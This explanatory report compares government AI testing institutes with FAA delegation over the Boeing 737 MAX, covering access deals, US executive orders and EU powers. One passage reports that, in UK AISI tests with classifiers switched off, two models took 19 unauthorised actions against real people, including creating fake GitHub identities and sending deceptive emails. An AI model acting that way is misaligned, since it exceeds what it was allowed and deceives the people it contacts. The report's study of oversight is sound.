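# Are government AI institutes becoming dependent on developers, as aviation regulators did?

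## What aviation regulators delegate and what AI institutes do

Government AI institutes test advanced AI models and advise government about them, usually without the power to license or block a model. The most prominent are the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both rely on developers, the companies that train and release the models, for early access, test results, background information and experienced staff.

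Aviation regulators have relied on industry for much longer than AI institutes have. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' own employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft, and inquiries into the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes raised concerns about that practice. The comparison with AI institutes is useful only once it is clear that a different party holds the legal power in each system.

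### From an engineer's test to an FAA certificate

An airliner needs three approvals before it can carry passengers. The type certificate approves the design. The production certificate approves the factory and its quality controls. The airworthiness certificate approves a single aircraft as built to the certified design and safe to fly, so every aircraft needs its own. Elias explains in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021), a briefing for the US Congress, that a type certificate normally stays valid indefinitely. The FAA can still suspend or revoke it.

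The FAA delegates part of this work, legally authorizing private people or firms to perform some of its own tasks. The practice is older than the agency. Federal officials relied on private individuals to inspect and test aircraft in the 1920s and began formally appointing company engineers in the 1940s. In 2005 the FAA created the present scheme for whole companies, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). The FAA argues that company staff can handle routine, well-established tasks while its own people concentrate on safety-critical and novel ones. Staffing is another reason. Elias counts about 1,350 staff in the FAA's certification service and about 1,600 manufacturers for them to oversee. In March 2021 thirteen of those manufacturers could perform type certification work on their own products. Boeing had delegated authority for all three kinds of certification.

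Under the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, a company that receives an ODA, called the ODA holder, must have at least one ODA unit. This is a group of two or more people, called unit members, who perform the authorised tasks under the company's supervision. Unit members are usually on the company's payroll, but they perform delegated tasks on the FAA's behalf. Elias quotes the FAA as saying that they are "legally distinct from and act independent of the organizations that employ them". Much of the later trouble stems from how heavily the system relies on that independence.

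In a typical case, a manufacturer might want to put a new seat in a new airliner. FAA regulations require the seat to protect its occupant in a crash of a given severity. Early in the project, the company proposes how it will prove this, and the FAA decides which judgements to leave to the ODA unit. A company engineer then straps a dummy into the seat, runs it down a test track, measures the forces and writes a report arguing that the design complies. In certification terms, the engineer has *shown* compliance, and someone else must *find* it. Here, that person is a unit member with the right expertise, who works for the same company and may know the engineer well. The unit member reads the report and can send it back or ask for another test. If satisfied, the unit member signs a statement that the seat meets the rule.

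That signature counts as a finding for the FAA. The agency may examine the evidence behind it or accept the finding without doing so. Once such findings cover every requirement for the whole design, the FAA issues the type certificate. When the first aircraft comes off the line, it is checked against the approved design. At Boeing, a unit member may do that check too.

By law, the FAA must approve a procedures manual for each new ODA holder, covering what the company may do and within what limits. It must inspect the delegated work and audit each ODA unit at least once every seven years. It must also assign its own specialists to makers of large airliners and their engines, to advise unit members and monitor their performance. According to Elias, the FAA can rescind a delegation at any time for any appropriate reason, and can reopen and reverse a delegate's decisions.

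Whether the agency can use that power depends partly on whether it has enough staff to do the work it takes back. The FAA's Seattle office, whose main job is to oversee Boeing's airliner business, had about 40 employees when Elias wrote. In 2015 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no comprehensive process for working out how many people it needed to oversee ODA holders.

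### The two institutes and their remits

The British government set up its institute in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, and placed it inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It changed the name to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), listed four subjects for early testing:

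- whether a model could help somebody carry out a cyber attack or make a weapon
- what it might do to society, for example through manipulation or biased output
- how well its safeguards hold up against people trying to break them
- whether it has abilities that could let it escape human control, such as deceiving its operators or copying itself

The AI Security Institute now reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. It has also begun researching how reliably models behave as their developers intend.

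According to the same founding paper, the institute is "not a regulator", would not designate any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for release decisions. Nearly three years later, its position had barely changed. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), UK AISI offered to help industry develop good practice and added that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

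The American body has had three names. The US government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its initial budget was $10 million, according to the EA Crux Project's reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as MeriTalk reported in *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*. It took its current name in the autumn of 2026, after the presidential order that Leong describes in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (2026), so its documents use "super intelligence" to mean roughly what others call AI.

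CAISSI's remit is narrower than UK AISI's on risk but broader on trade. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, says the centre is to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre is also to assess foreign models, including for hidden backdoors, serve as industry's main point of contact in government, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The description gives it no power to grant or refuse licences.

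### From a developer's offer to a published report

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed agreements with the US institute. That autumn Anthropic gave both institutes pre-release access to an upgraded version of its Claude 3.5 Sonnet for their first joint test. The institutes' staff ran their own tests on the model in biology, cyber attack and software development, and tried to get past its safeguards. They gave Anthropic their findings, and Anthropic then decided to release the model, which it did on 22 October. The institutes published their report about four weeks later.

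Nobody issued a certificate at any point in this sequence, and the report had no pass mark. The public could already use the model by the time it read the results. The institutes had a chance to tell the company something it did not know while the company could still act on it. That chance is worth having, and UK AISI describes its role in much the same way, as supporting companies' safety-related decisions.

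Testers need much less from a developer once its model is public. In July 2026 the institutes jointly tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could help with cyber attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) records that Moonshot had released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights, the numbers that make up the model, by 27 July. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the company's help. So only a developer can give testers time with a model before release and the inside knowledge that makes results easier to interpret.

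### A power handed down and a favour received

No airliner can enter service without certificates from the FAA, so the FAA can delegate part of the certification work to a company through an Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) and later take it back. If the FAA withdraws an ODA, the company can no longer approve its own work, and the FAA keeps every power it had before.

An AI institute has no approval power to delegate. It depends on companies for access to their models, and if a company withdraws that access, the institute can't do its work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that UK AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 created a voluntary framework for developers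 to give the government access to some models up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. The order does not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", according to a clause quoted by the law firm Taft in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

This makes aviation's safeguards harder to copy, because many of them are conditions that a regulator sets when it delegates its own authority. The FAA can insist on a procedures manual because the company wants the delegated authority. An AI institute that made a similar demand would have to offer something else in return, or ask Parliament or Congress for a power it lacks.

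The institutes are less dependent than the FAA in one respect, because UK AISI and CAISI write and run tests themselves. In the seat example, the manufacturer designed, ran and wrote up the test, and someone on its payroll judged the result for the FAA. The institutes' weakness is in getting access to the model and in influencing what happens after the test.

### Four questions about dependence

"Dependence" is too vague to measure, so it helps to split it into four questions that apply to both aviation regulators and AI institutes. The answers below start with the formal arrangements.

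FAA regulations determine what a manufacturer has to prove, and the manufacturer proposes how to prove it. An AI institute chooses its own tests, but the developer chooses which model to offer, when to offer it, and how much background information to provide.

The FAA can usually compel manufacturers to provide what it asks for by withholding a certificate until they do, while UK AISI and CAISI can only make requests of AI developers.

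The FAA can inspect, audit and overturn delegated work. According to the founding paper of 2023, most evaluations of advanced AI models were taking place inside the leading companies, and governments and outsiders could not verify the results. The institutes exist largely to improve on that.

The FAA can stop an aircraft's release by refusing a certificate, but neither AI institute can stop the release of a model. The American government can, as it showed in June 2026. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, reports that Anthropic took two new models offline within days of unveiling them, to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. OpenAI then limited a new model to customers whom the administration had approved. O'Brien writes that the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had "effectively banned"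 Anthropic's strongest cybersecurity model. The government acted by directive, not through a standing approval system in which CAISI's test results would have a fixed place.

Dependence also differs from regulatory capture, in which a regulator's work is skewed toward the interests of the industry it oversees. The best-known version of the idea is the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A body can be captured even if it has every legal power, and depending heavily on a company does not always stop it from publishing findings the company dislikes. Dependence makes capture easier, because it gives the company something to withhold. The AI institutes do not regulate, so the term "capture" fits them only loosely. A developer could still influence their choice of tests, the wording of a report or the advice that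 reaches a minister in its own favour. CAISSI is harder to judge than UK AISI, because part of its official job is to help the industry it tests.

The claim that the institutes are drifting toward dependence is about change since 2023, so a high level of dependence today does not establish it. The FAA began with full legal power and delegated more over time; Elias notes that the ODA programme expanded over some fifteen years despite concerns about the agency's oversight. The institutes began with no power over developers, so drift would mean that the answer to at least one of the four questions had moved toward the developers, for instance if an institute that once ran its own tests came to rely mainly on reviewing the companies' tests.

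Some changes are hard to score on this basis. In 2025 UK AISI began a research partnership with Google DeepMind that included shared data, and it deepened its work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere. More data helps the testers check a company's statements, but it also gives them more to lose if the company stops cooperating. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to hold new models back from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the resulting loss of access at 17 days. This temporarily weakened the institute's position, but the pressure came from another government rather than from the developers.

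## How the FAA came to depend on Boeing over the 737 MAX

The FAA had full legal powers, but it approved the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017 without understanding software that could push the plane's nose down on its own.

That software was central to two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) counts 346 deaths, plus a diver who died during the recovery in Indonesia.

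The Transportation Department's inspector general, committees of Congress and an international panel of regulators all investigated. They agree on most of what happened, but not on how much delegation was to blame.

### A new system in an old design

Boeing applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as a version of the 737, which the FAA had first approved in 1967. Under the Changed Product Rule, the FAA had to examine only the parts Boeing had changed and the parts those changes affected. The special committee that reviewed the FAA's certification process counted 93 certification plans for the project in its *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). The FAA at first kept 58 of them and delegated 35 to Boeing's ODA unit. What Boeing told the agency early in the project played a key role in that split, so it influenced what the FAA would review itself.

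The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how the aircraft pitched up and down. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the adjustable tail surface that tilts the nose up or down. Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where the aircraft might otherwise have failed to meet the FAA's handling requirements. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, vanes on the fuselage that measure the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could wrongly push the nose down.

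Boeing's safety analysis depended on how fast a pilot would react to such a fault. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the fullest account of this analysis. The FAA convened the review panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. FAA guidance for flight tests allowed one second to notice a fault and three more to respond. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing assumed a pilot could overcome.

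The panel found no studies to support those reaction times. The three-second figure dated from decades earlier, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. Test pilots also have the advantage of knowing which fault is coming. Airline pilots in a NASA study took much longer to respond, even when they expected the event.

In the analysis, Boeing classed an MCAS failure as "hazardous", which meant its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. Boeing met that limit by multiplying the probability that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight range at the time. MCAS could therefore fail a thousand times as often as the limit and still pass. In the panel's view, the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests, and using it in a safety calculation was not standard practice.

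In another analysis, Boeing identified the failure of an angle-of-attack sensor as potentially "catastrophic" but accepted the risk because it judged such a failure extremely unlikely. The Columbian quotes the inspector general's finding that Boeing considered the analysis an internal document, so the FAA neither received it nor had to review it.

### The change of March 2016

The MAX made its first test flight in January 2016. In flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, and it extended MCAS to cover those conditions. The redesign, which Elias dates to March 2016, gave the software much more power to lower the nose. According to a revised hazard assessment that year, a failure would be catastrophic if the pilot took more than 10 seconds to react.

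Boeing did not send the FAA certification documents describing the increase, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). The National quotes the inspector general as finding that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need did not. An early draft of the pilots' manual had described MCAS, but the description was removed during certification, which left those officials even less able to judge what training was needed.

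Boeing also presented MCAS as a modification of a system already on the 737. The FAA therefore did not make it an area of emphasis, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification* (2020).

The certification documents did little to correct that impression. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that many of them were revisions of documents for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several files. Boeing had not updated its certification plans to cover the low-speed function. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard analysis, too late to influence the design. The detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. An FAA engineer who read everything Boeing had submitted would not have learned how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabilizer.

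The FAA had originally reserved the right to review MCAS itself (Insurance Journal, 2020), but in September 2016, six months after the redesign, it delegated certification of the flight-control computer, including MCAS, to Boeing. This gave a unit within Boeing final approval of the software, and the FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

MCAS used the stabilizer in a way the regulations had not anticipated. The international panel thought that if FAA engineers had been fully informed, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, a formal document in which the agency and the manufacturer settle how an unusual feature must comply. The paper would probably have exposed the danger that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator, the tail surface that pilots move with the control column.

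### The months between the crashes

In August 2017 Boeing found that some MAX aircraft lacked a working cockpit warning of a possible angle-of-attack sensor failure. According to Elias, Boeing never formally notified the FAA or its customers, though it mentioned the problem in revised certification documents that October. Neither of the aircraft that crashed had the warning.

On both flights a faulty sensor set off MCAS. Each time a pilot brought the nose back up, the software waited five seconds and pushed it down again if the sensor still indicated that the nose was too high. On the Lion Air flight this happened more than 20 times.

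The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November 2018, telling pilots how to respond. Later that month its analysts estimated that the existing design would cause 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the agency's limit of one per ten million. The estimate implied roughly 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA concluded that Boeing had to redesign the software, but that the new pilot procedures would contain the risk until July 2019.

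The FAA reached that conclusion before examining MCAS closely. Some of its certification engineers first saw a full account of the system during the detailed review, which began in January 2019. Boeing was working toward a 12 April target for the redesign when the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed. China and the European Union grounded the MAX immediately. The FAA followed on 13 March and kept it grounded until November 2020.

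### What the inquiries blamed

Much of the blame falls on poor communication. In a February 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but that weaknesses in the process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the FAA had relied on Boeing to point out significant changes. FAA flight-test staff also had information that their colleagues needed. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that the FAA conceded that communication had been poor both with Boeing and inside the agency.

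The FAA was also short of people who could have pieced the information together. Only 24 of the 45 staff in its Boeing oversight office were engineers, six of them senior, while Boeing's ODA organisation had about 1,500 people. Two technical staff covered each of Boeing's airliner programmes, and some were new to the work. The office had to approve the items the FAA had kept and also supervise the work it had delegated. The agency had very few specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with machines, and nobody designed a human-factors test for MCAS.

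Schedule pressure is harder to link to a particular decision. Boeing was competing with the Airbus A320neo, which entered service in early 2016, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed production pressure among the causes of the flawed design. The international panel found typographical errors and inconsistent definitions in formal papers, which could indicate haste. It also reported signs of undue pressure on unit members working on the MAX. But Insurance Journal reported that none of the pressure cases described in the inspector general's timeline related directly to the MAX.

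The House report, by the committee's Democratic staff, went furthest in blaming the relationship between the company and the agency. It called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and attributed this to regulatory capture. It also argued that having Boeing's employees represent the FAA inherently created conflicts of interest. The inspector general more narrowly criticized the structure of Boeing's ODA for not ensuring that its personnel were independent enough.

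Prosecutors pursued the possibility that Boeing had deliberately deceived the agency. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with deceiving the FAA about MCAS, which had left the system out of aircraft manuals and training materials. Under a deferred prosecution agreement, which let Boeing avoid a trial if it kept to certain terms, the company agreed to pay:

- a criminal penalty of $243.6 million
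- $1.77 billion to buyers of the aircraft
- $500 million into a fund for the victims' beneficiaries

In 2024 the department decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and Boeing agreed to plead guilty. A federal judge rejected the plea deal that December. The department then chose not to prosecute, and in November 2025 the same judge dismissed the charge.

### Whether delegation caused the failure

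A special committee of aviation and safety experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary defended delegation in January 2020. It judged the certification system effective and warned that radical changes could endanger the expertise the system depended on. It cited the fall in the US airline fatality rate from 80.9 to 0.6 per 100 million passengers between fiscal years 1996 and 2019, a period throughout which the FAA delegated certification work.

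That record shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but not that delegation made it safer, because technology, training and procedures were improving too, as the committee acknowledged. The 2019 figure also excludes the 346 deaths in the two MAX crashes, which fell within that financial year but involved foreign airlines. With about a billion US passengers a year, a rate of 0.6 deaths per 100 million means about six deaths.

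The committee's more specific defence is stronger. The FAA had kept responsibility for MCAS through several years of design review, and both Boeing and the FAA tested the system in flight. FAA rules did not require tests that combined a mechanical failure with a human error. Boeing and FAA inspectors believed that a faulty MCAS would look like a runaway stabilizer, for which pilots already had a checklist. An FAA engineer working from the same assumptions might well have approved the system too. Two senior Republicans on the House committee similarly said, in a statement carried by AJOT, that the FAA had followed its process but that the assumptions behind its decisions needed to be re-evaluated. The committee's Democratic staff were harsher, concluding that the rules were inadequate if an aircraft could comply with them and crash twice in five months.

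The timing of the MCAS redesign supports part of the special committee's defence. When Boeing redesigned the software in March 2016, the FAA still had the authority to approve MCAS, but this was of little use because its certification engineers missed the change.

Delegation did make things worse six months later. The FAA had an outdated understanding of the system when it passed the approval to Boeing, and its own engineers lost a chance to ask about the final design. The international panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

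When the FAA recertified the MAX, it kept the compliance findings for itself instead of delegating them, HSToday reports. Ending delegation did not by itself make the agency's tests independent. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Elias adds that at least one FAA pilot appeared to have been complicit.

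The evidence best fits the Joint Authorities Technical Review's judgement that, with adequate engagement and oversight, "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety". The FAA provided too little of either. But delegation and weak oversight also reinforced each other. An office with 24 engineers would have struggled to examine 93 certification plans itself, so it had a strong reason to delegate. The panel suspected that the resulting lack of involvement left those engineers without the technical insight to judge Boeing's work.

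### Warning signs for AI institutes

AI institutes could lose sight of a model in many of the ways the FAA lost sight of MCAS. Published test reports might reveal some of the signs below, but others would probably emerge only through staff or an official audit.

- A developer changes a model after the institute has tested it, then releases it without telling the testers or giving them time to test again.
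- The developer's own description of what is new determines which parts of the model the institute examines most closely.
- The institute receives summaries of the developer's safety analyses without the assumptions behind them, or receives them too late to affect the release.
- One team at the institute knows about a problem, but the people writing the report or advising ministers do not.
- The same few specialists run the institute's tests and review the developers' tests, with no time to repeat an important result.
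- As a release date approaches, the institute starts to accept the developer's results for work it had planned to do itself.
- Both sides follow the agreed procedure, but nobody has checked its assumptions about how people will use the model or respond when it fails.
- After an incident, the institute's experts learn for the first time how the system works.

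## Who decides which models an institute may test

The FAA could have demanded any document about the 737 MAX, but its engineers didn't know what to ask for. An AI institute has to start by asking the developer for access to the model itself.

### What the developer chooses

A company that agrees to a test must still decide which version of the model to hand over, because developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before launch. Testing an early version gives the company time to fix what the testers find, but the released model may behave differently from the one they tested. A later version is closer to the released model but leaves less time for fixes.

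The company also decides how much time the testers get. They can ask a model a few hundred questions in an afternoon, but testing whether it can complete a long cyber attack takes far more preparation.

Whether a model's safeguards are on during testing matters just as much. Released models refuse many dangerous requests, and separate filters called classifiers catch others. Testing with these safeguards on shows what an ordinary user could get from the model, but not what someone who had found a way around them could get, so testers also want a version without them. They need the developer's help to get one if the model's weights are private.

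In July 2026, UK AISI tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with key classifiers off and a live internet connection. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that the institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute then began building tighter network controls. A developer can reasonably hesitate to give an institute this much access.

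Confidentiality terms determine what the testers may publish and who else in government may see the results. The US institute's first agreements with developers did not provide for public transparency about testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for lawmakers.

A company that dislikes the terms can decline to have its model tested before release. This breaks no law in Britain, and the institute can still test the model after its public release, with whatever access an ordinary customer gets. The formal position is the same in the United States, although events in 2026 made refusal look riskier.

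### From a summit pledge to five agreements

The voluntary system dates from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments and leading developers agreed that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. The pledge had no legal force and left the practical terms open. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the British institute their newest models before launch.

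The American institute's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI followed that August. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* called them the first of their kind. The agreements were to give the institute access to "major new models" before and after public release, a phrase that leaves open which models count as major.

A year later the practice had become routine for a few companies. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were still sharing models with the British and American testers, though no rule required it. Hersey saw this as an attempt to avoid strict regulation. If that is right, the institutes have had something to offer in return for access after all, because a company that cooperates can argue that nobody needs to compel it. But that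 argument helps the company only while regulation remains a real possibility.

In May 2026 the American centre signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, covering evaluations before release and some joint research. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described them as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. The centre had also renegotiated its two older agreements. According to the official announcement, reprinted in OrangeSlices AI's *DOC NIST's CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, these now reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan.

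CAISI now had agreements with five developers, up from two. The renegotiation also showed that a new administration could alter the terms as easily as a company that changed its mind.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

A month later President Trump signed an order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that set up a second route to early access alongside CAISSI's agreements. The order gives the lead to the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency. NIST, CAISSI's parent body, has a consulting role.

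The process begins with classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director uses the results to decide whether the model is a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't make whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon part of that decision, though CAISI's remit includes biosecurity.

The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners, and the public may get the model after they do. Because 30 days is a maximum, a company that offered three days would still comply with the order. An earlier draft asked for up to 90 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, and industry representatives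 argued that such a long wait would slow product launches.

The order's confidentiality terms mainly favour the developer. The government's access is subject to requirements on nondisclosure, intellectual property, cybersecurity and the risk of insider leaks, but the order contains no requirement to publish results.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the deadline at the start of August, and on 4 August White House staff went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The White House did not plan to publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), only participating companies would learn the details.

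Nolan pieced together some of the framework's contents from sources and other reporting. It applies to closed models, those whose weights the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. One person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Companies should submit a version as close to launch-ready as possible. During the review, the government would hold the model in a high-security environment and log access to it, and the developer's employees would face limits on using it.

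Asking for a nearly finished model addresses one of the failures in the MAX case, where Boeing changed MCAS after the FAA had formed its view of the system. But asking this late also means that the company learns of any serious finding when it has the least time to act on it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group that wants enforceable rules, objected to the secrecy, arguing that a public rulebook doesn't work if only the companies know what is in it. On 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished. By then Protect Democracy, a campaign group, had sued federal agencies for details (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The government handed over 132 pages within days, but Marcus thought they revealed very little (2026, *Secret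 US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

It is also unclear who does the testing. Nolan reports that officials from several parts of the administration, rather than a single agency, would run the review. The NSA has a key role, and DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reports that the agency's deputy director would like access to every model but did not say which companies were participating. CAISI still has its own agreements, but it is no longer the obvious place for a developer to take a new model. A White House directive had also restricted the centre in June (Gizmodo, *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*).

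The order rules out compulsory licensing or clearance, so nobody may use the framework to block a release. Critics doubted that this made much difference in practice. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

The restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI that June give the phrase some support. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did not reach the public until 9 July because the government wanted time to assess it. In *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), CNBC's sources said that the administration was choosing which companies could use the newest models, but a White House official told CNBC that it does not approve releases. Still, a developer deciding in August 2026 whether to volunteer a model knew about the June restrictions on Anthropic.

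### Seventeen days without early access in Britain

UK AISI learned in September how much its access to models depended on the US government. Anthropic had already withheld a new model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute, announcing that only a set of American organisations could use it. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to widen access to other partners, including international ones. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

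Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) names Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models as the affected models and counts this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month.

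Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that a senior official told Politico the US government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. If a new model is good at finding flaws in software, the first government to use it can repair its own software first. The official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies".

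The request resembled the sequence in the executive order, under which the US government sees a model before trusted partners do. In August, Axios had been unable to find out whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. The British government did not respond when Axios asked.

Anthropic appeared to comply. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

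On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had since changed its mind, and that American developers could again give the institute early access without damaging their relations with the White House. Reuters repeated the report in a story carried by The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), but received no immediate comment from the companies or Trump's representatives.

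Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days matches the time between those two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, since Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before the first report. The reversal also came too late for three of the models, which had launched by the time the request became public. Testing them in mid-October could no longer influence whether or how the companies released them.

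The reversal also gave the institute no new right. It let Anthropic and OpenAI share their models if they wished, as they could before, but the episode had shown that a third party could interrupt the arrangement. There is no public sign that either developer wanted to stop cooperating with UK AISI, and they stopped because their home government asked them to.

Foreign aviation authorities are in a stronger position than UK AISI. When China and the European Union grounded the MAX before the FAA did, they didn't need Boeing's cooperation or Washington's permission, because they could close their own airspace to the aircraft. UK AISI has no comparable power when another government blocks its access to a developer's models.

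### Access as a legal power in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, regulates general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It gives the European Commission two ways to examine them.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires developers to keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission's specialist unit, evaluate the model itself when the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient, or when it wants to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an investigation by issuing a formal alert. The Commission can require access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry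 out the evaluation. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The duties on developers took effect in August 2025, and these enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since late July 2026, postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but not the enforcement powers over general-purpose models. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, which is too short a time to tell how readily it will use them.

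On paper, Article 92 lets the AI Office insist on testing a model, which UK AISI cannot do, but it doesn't provide for a routine test before each release. The Act's duties apply to models that a developer places on the European market, and the Commission would normally ask for documents before it asked for access to the model. The two articles would do little to help an institute that wants two weeks with a new model before launch.

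The Act also probably does not cover a model that nobody in Europe can buy, even if European governments might want to know what it can do. This was the situation in the September episode, because Anthropic had made Mythos 5.1 available only to American organisations.

### Bills in Washington and London

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make testing compulsory. The most direct is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and bar them from deploying a system until they had complied. The Congressional Research Service also points to the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of certain models before deployment.

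Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues in July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. The bill would write CAISSI into law but give compulsory access to private auditors instead. According to Cybersecurity Dive, large developers would have to hire a licensed auditor, give it "sufficient access to company materials" and let it report to CAISSI. Trahan has argued that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where the public can question it, and not inside the national security apparatus.

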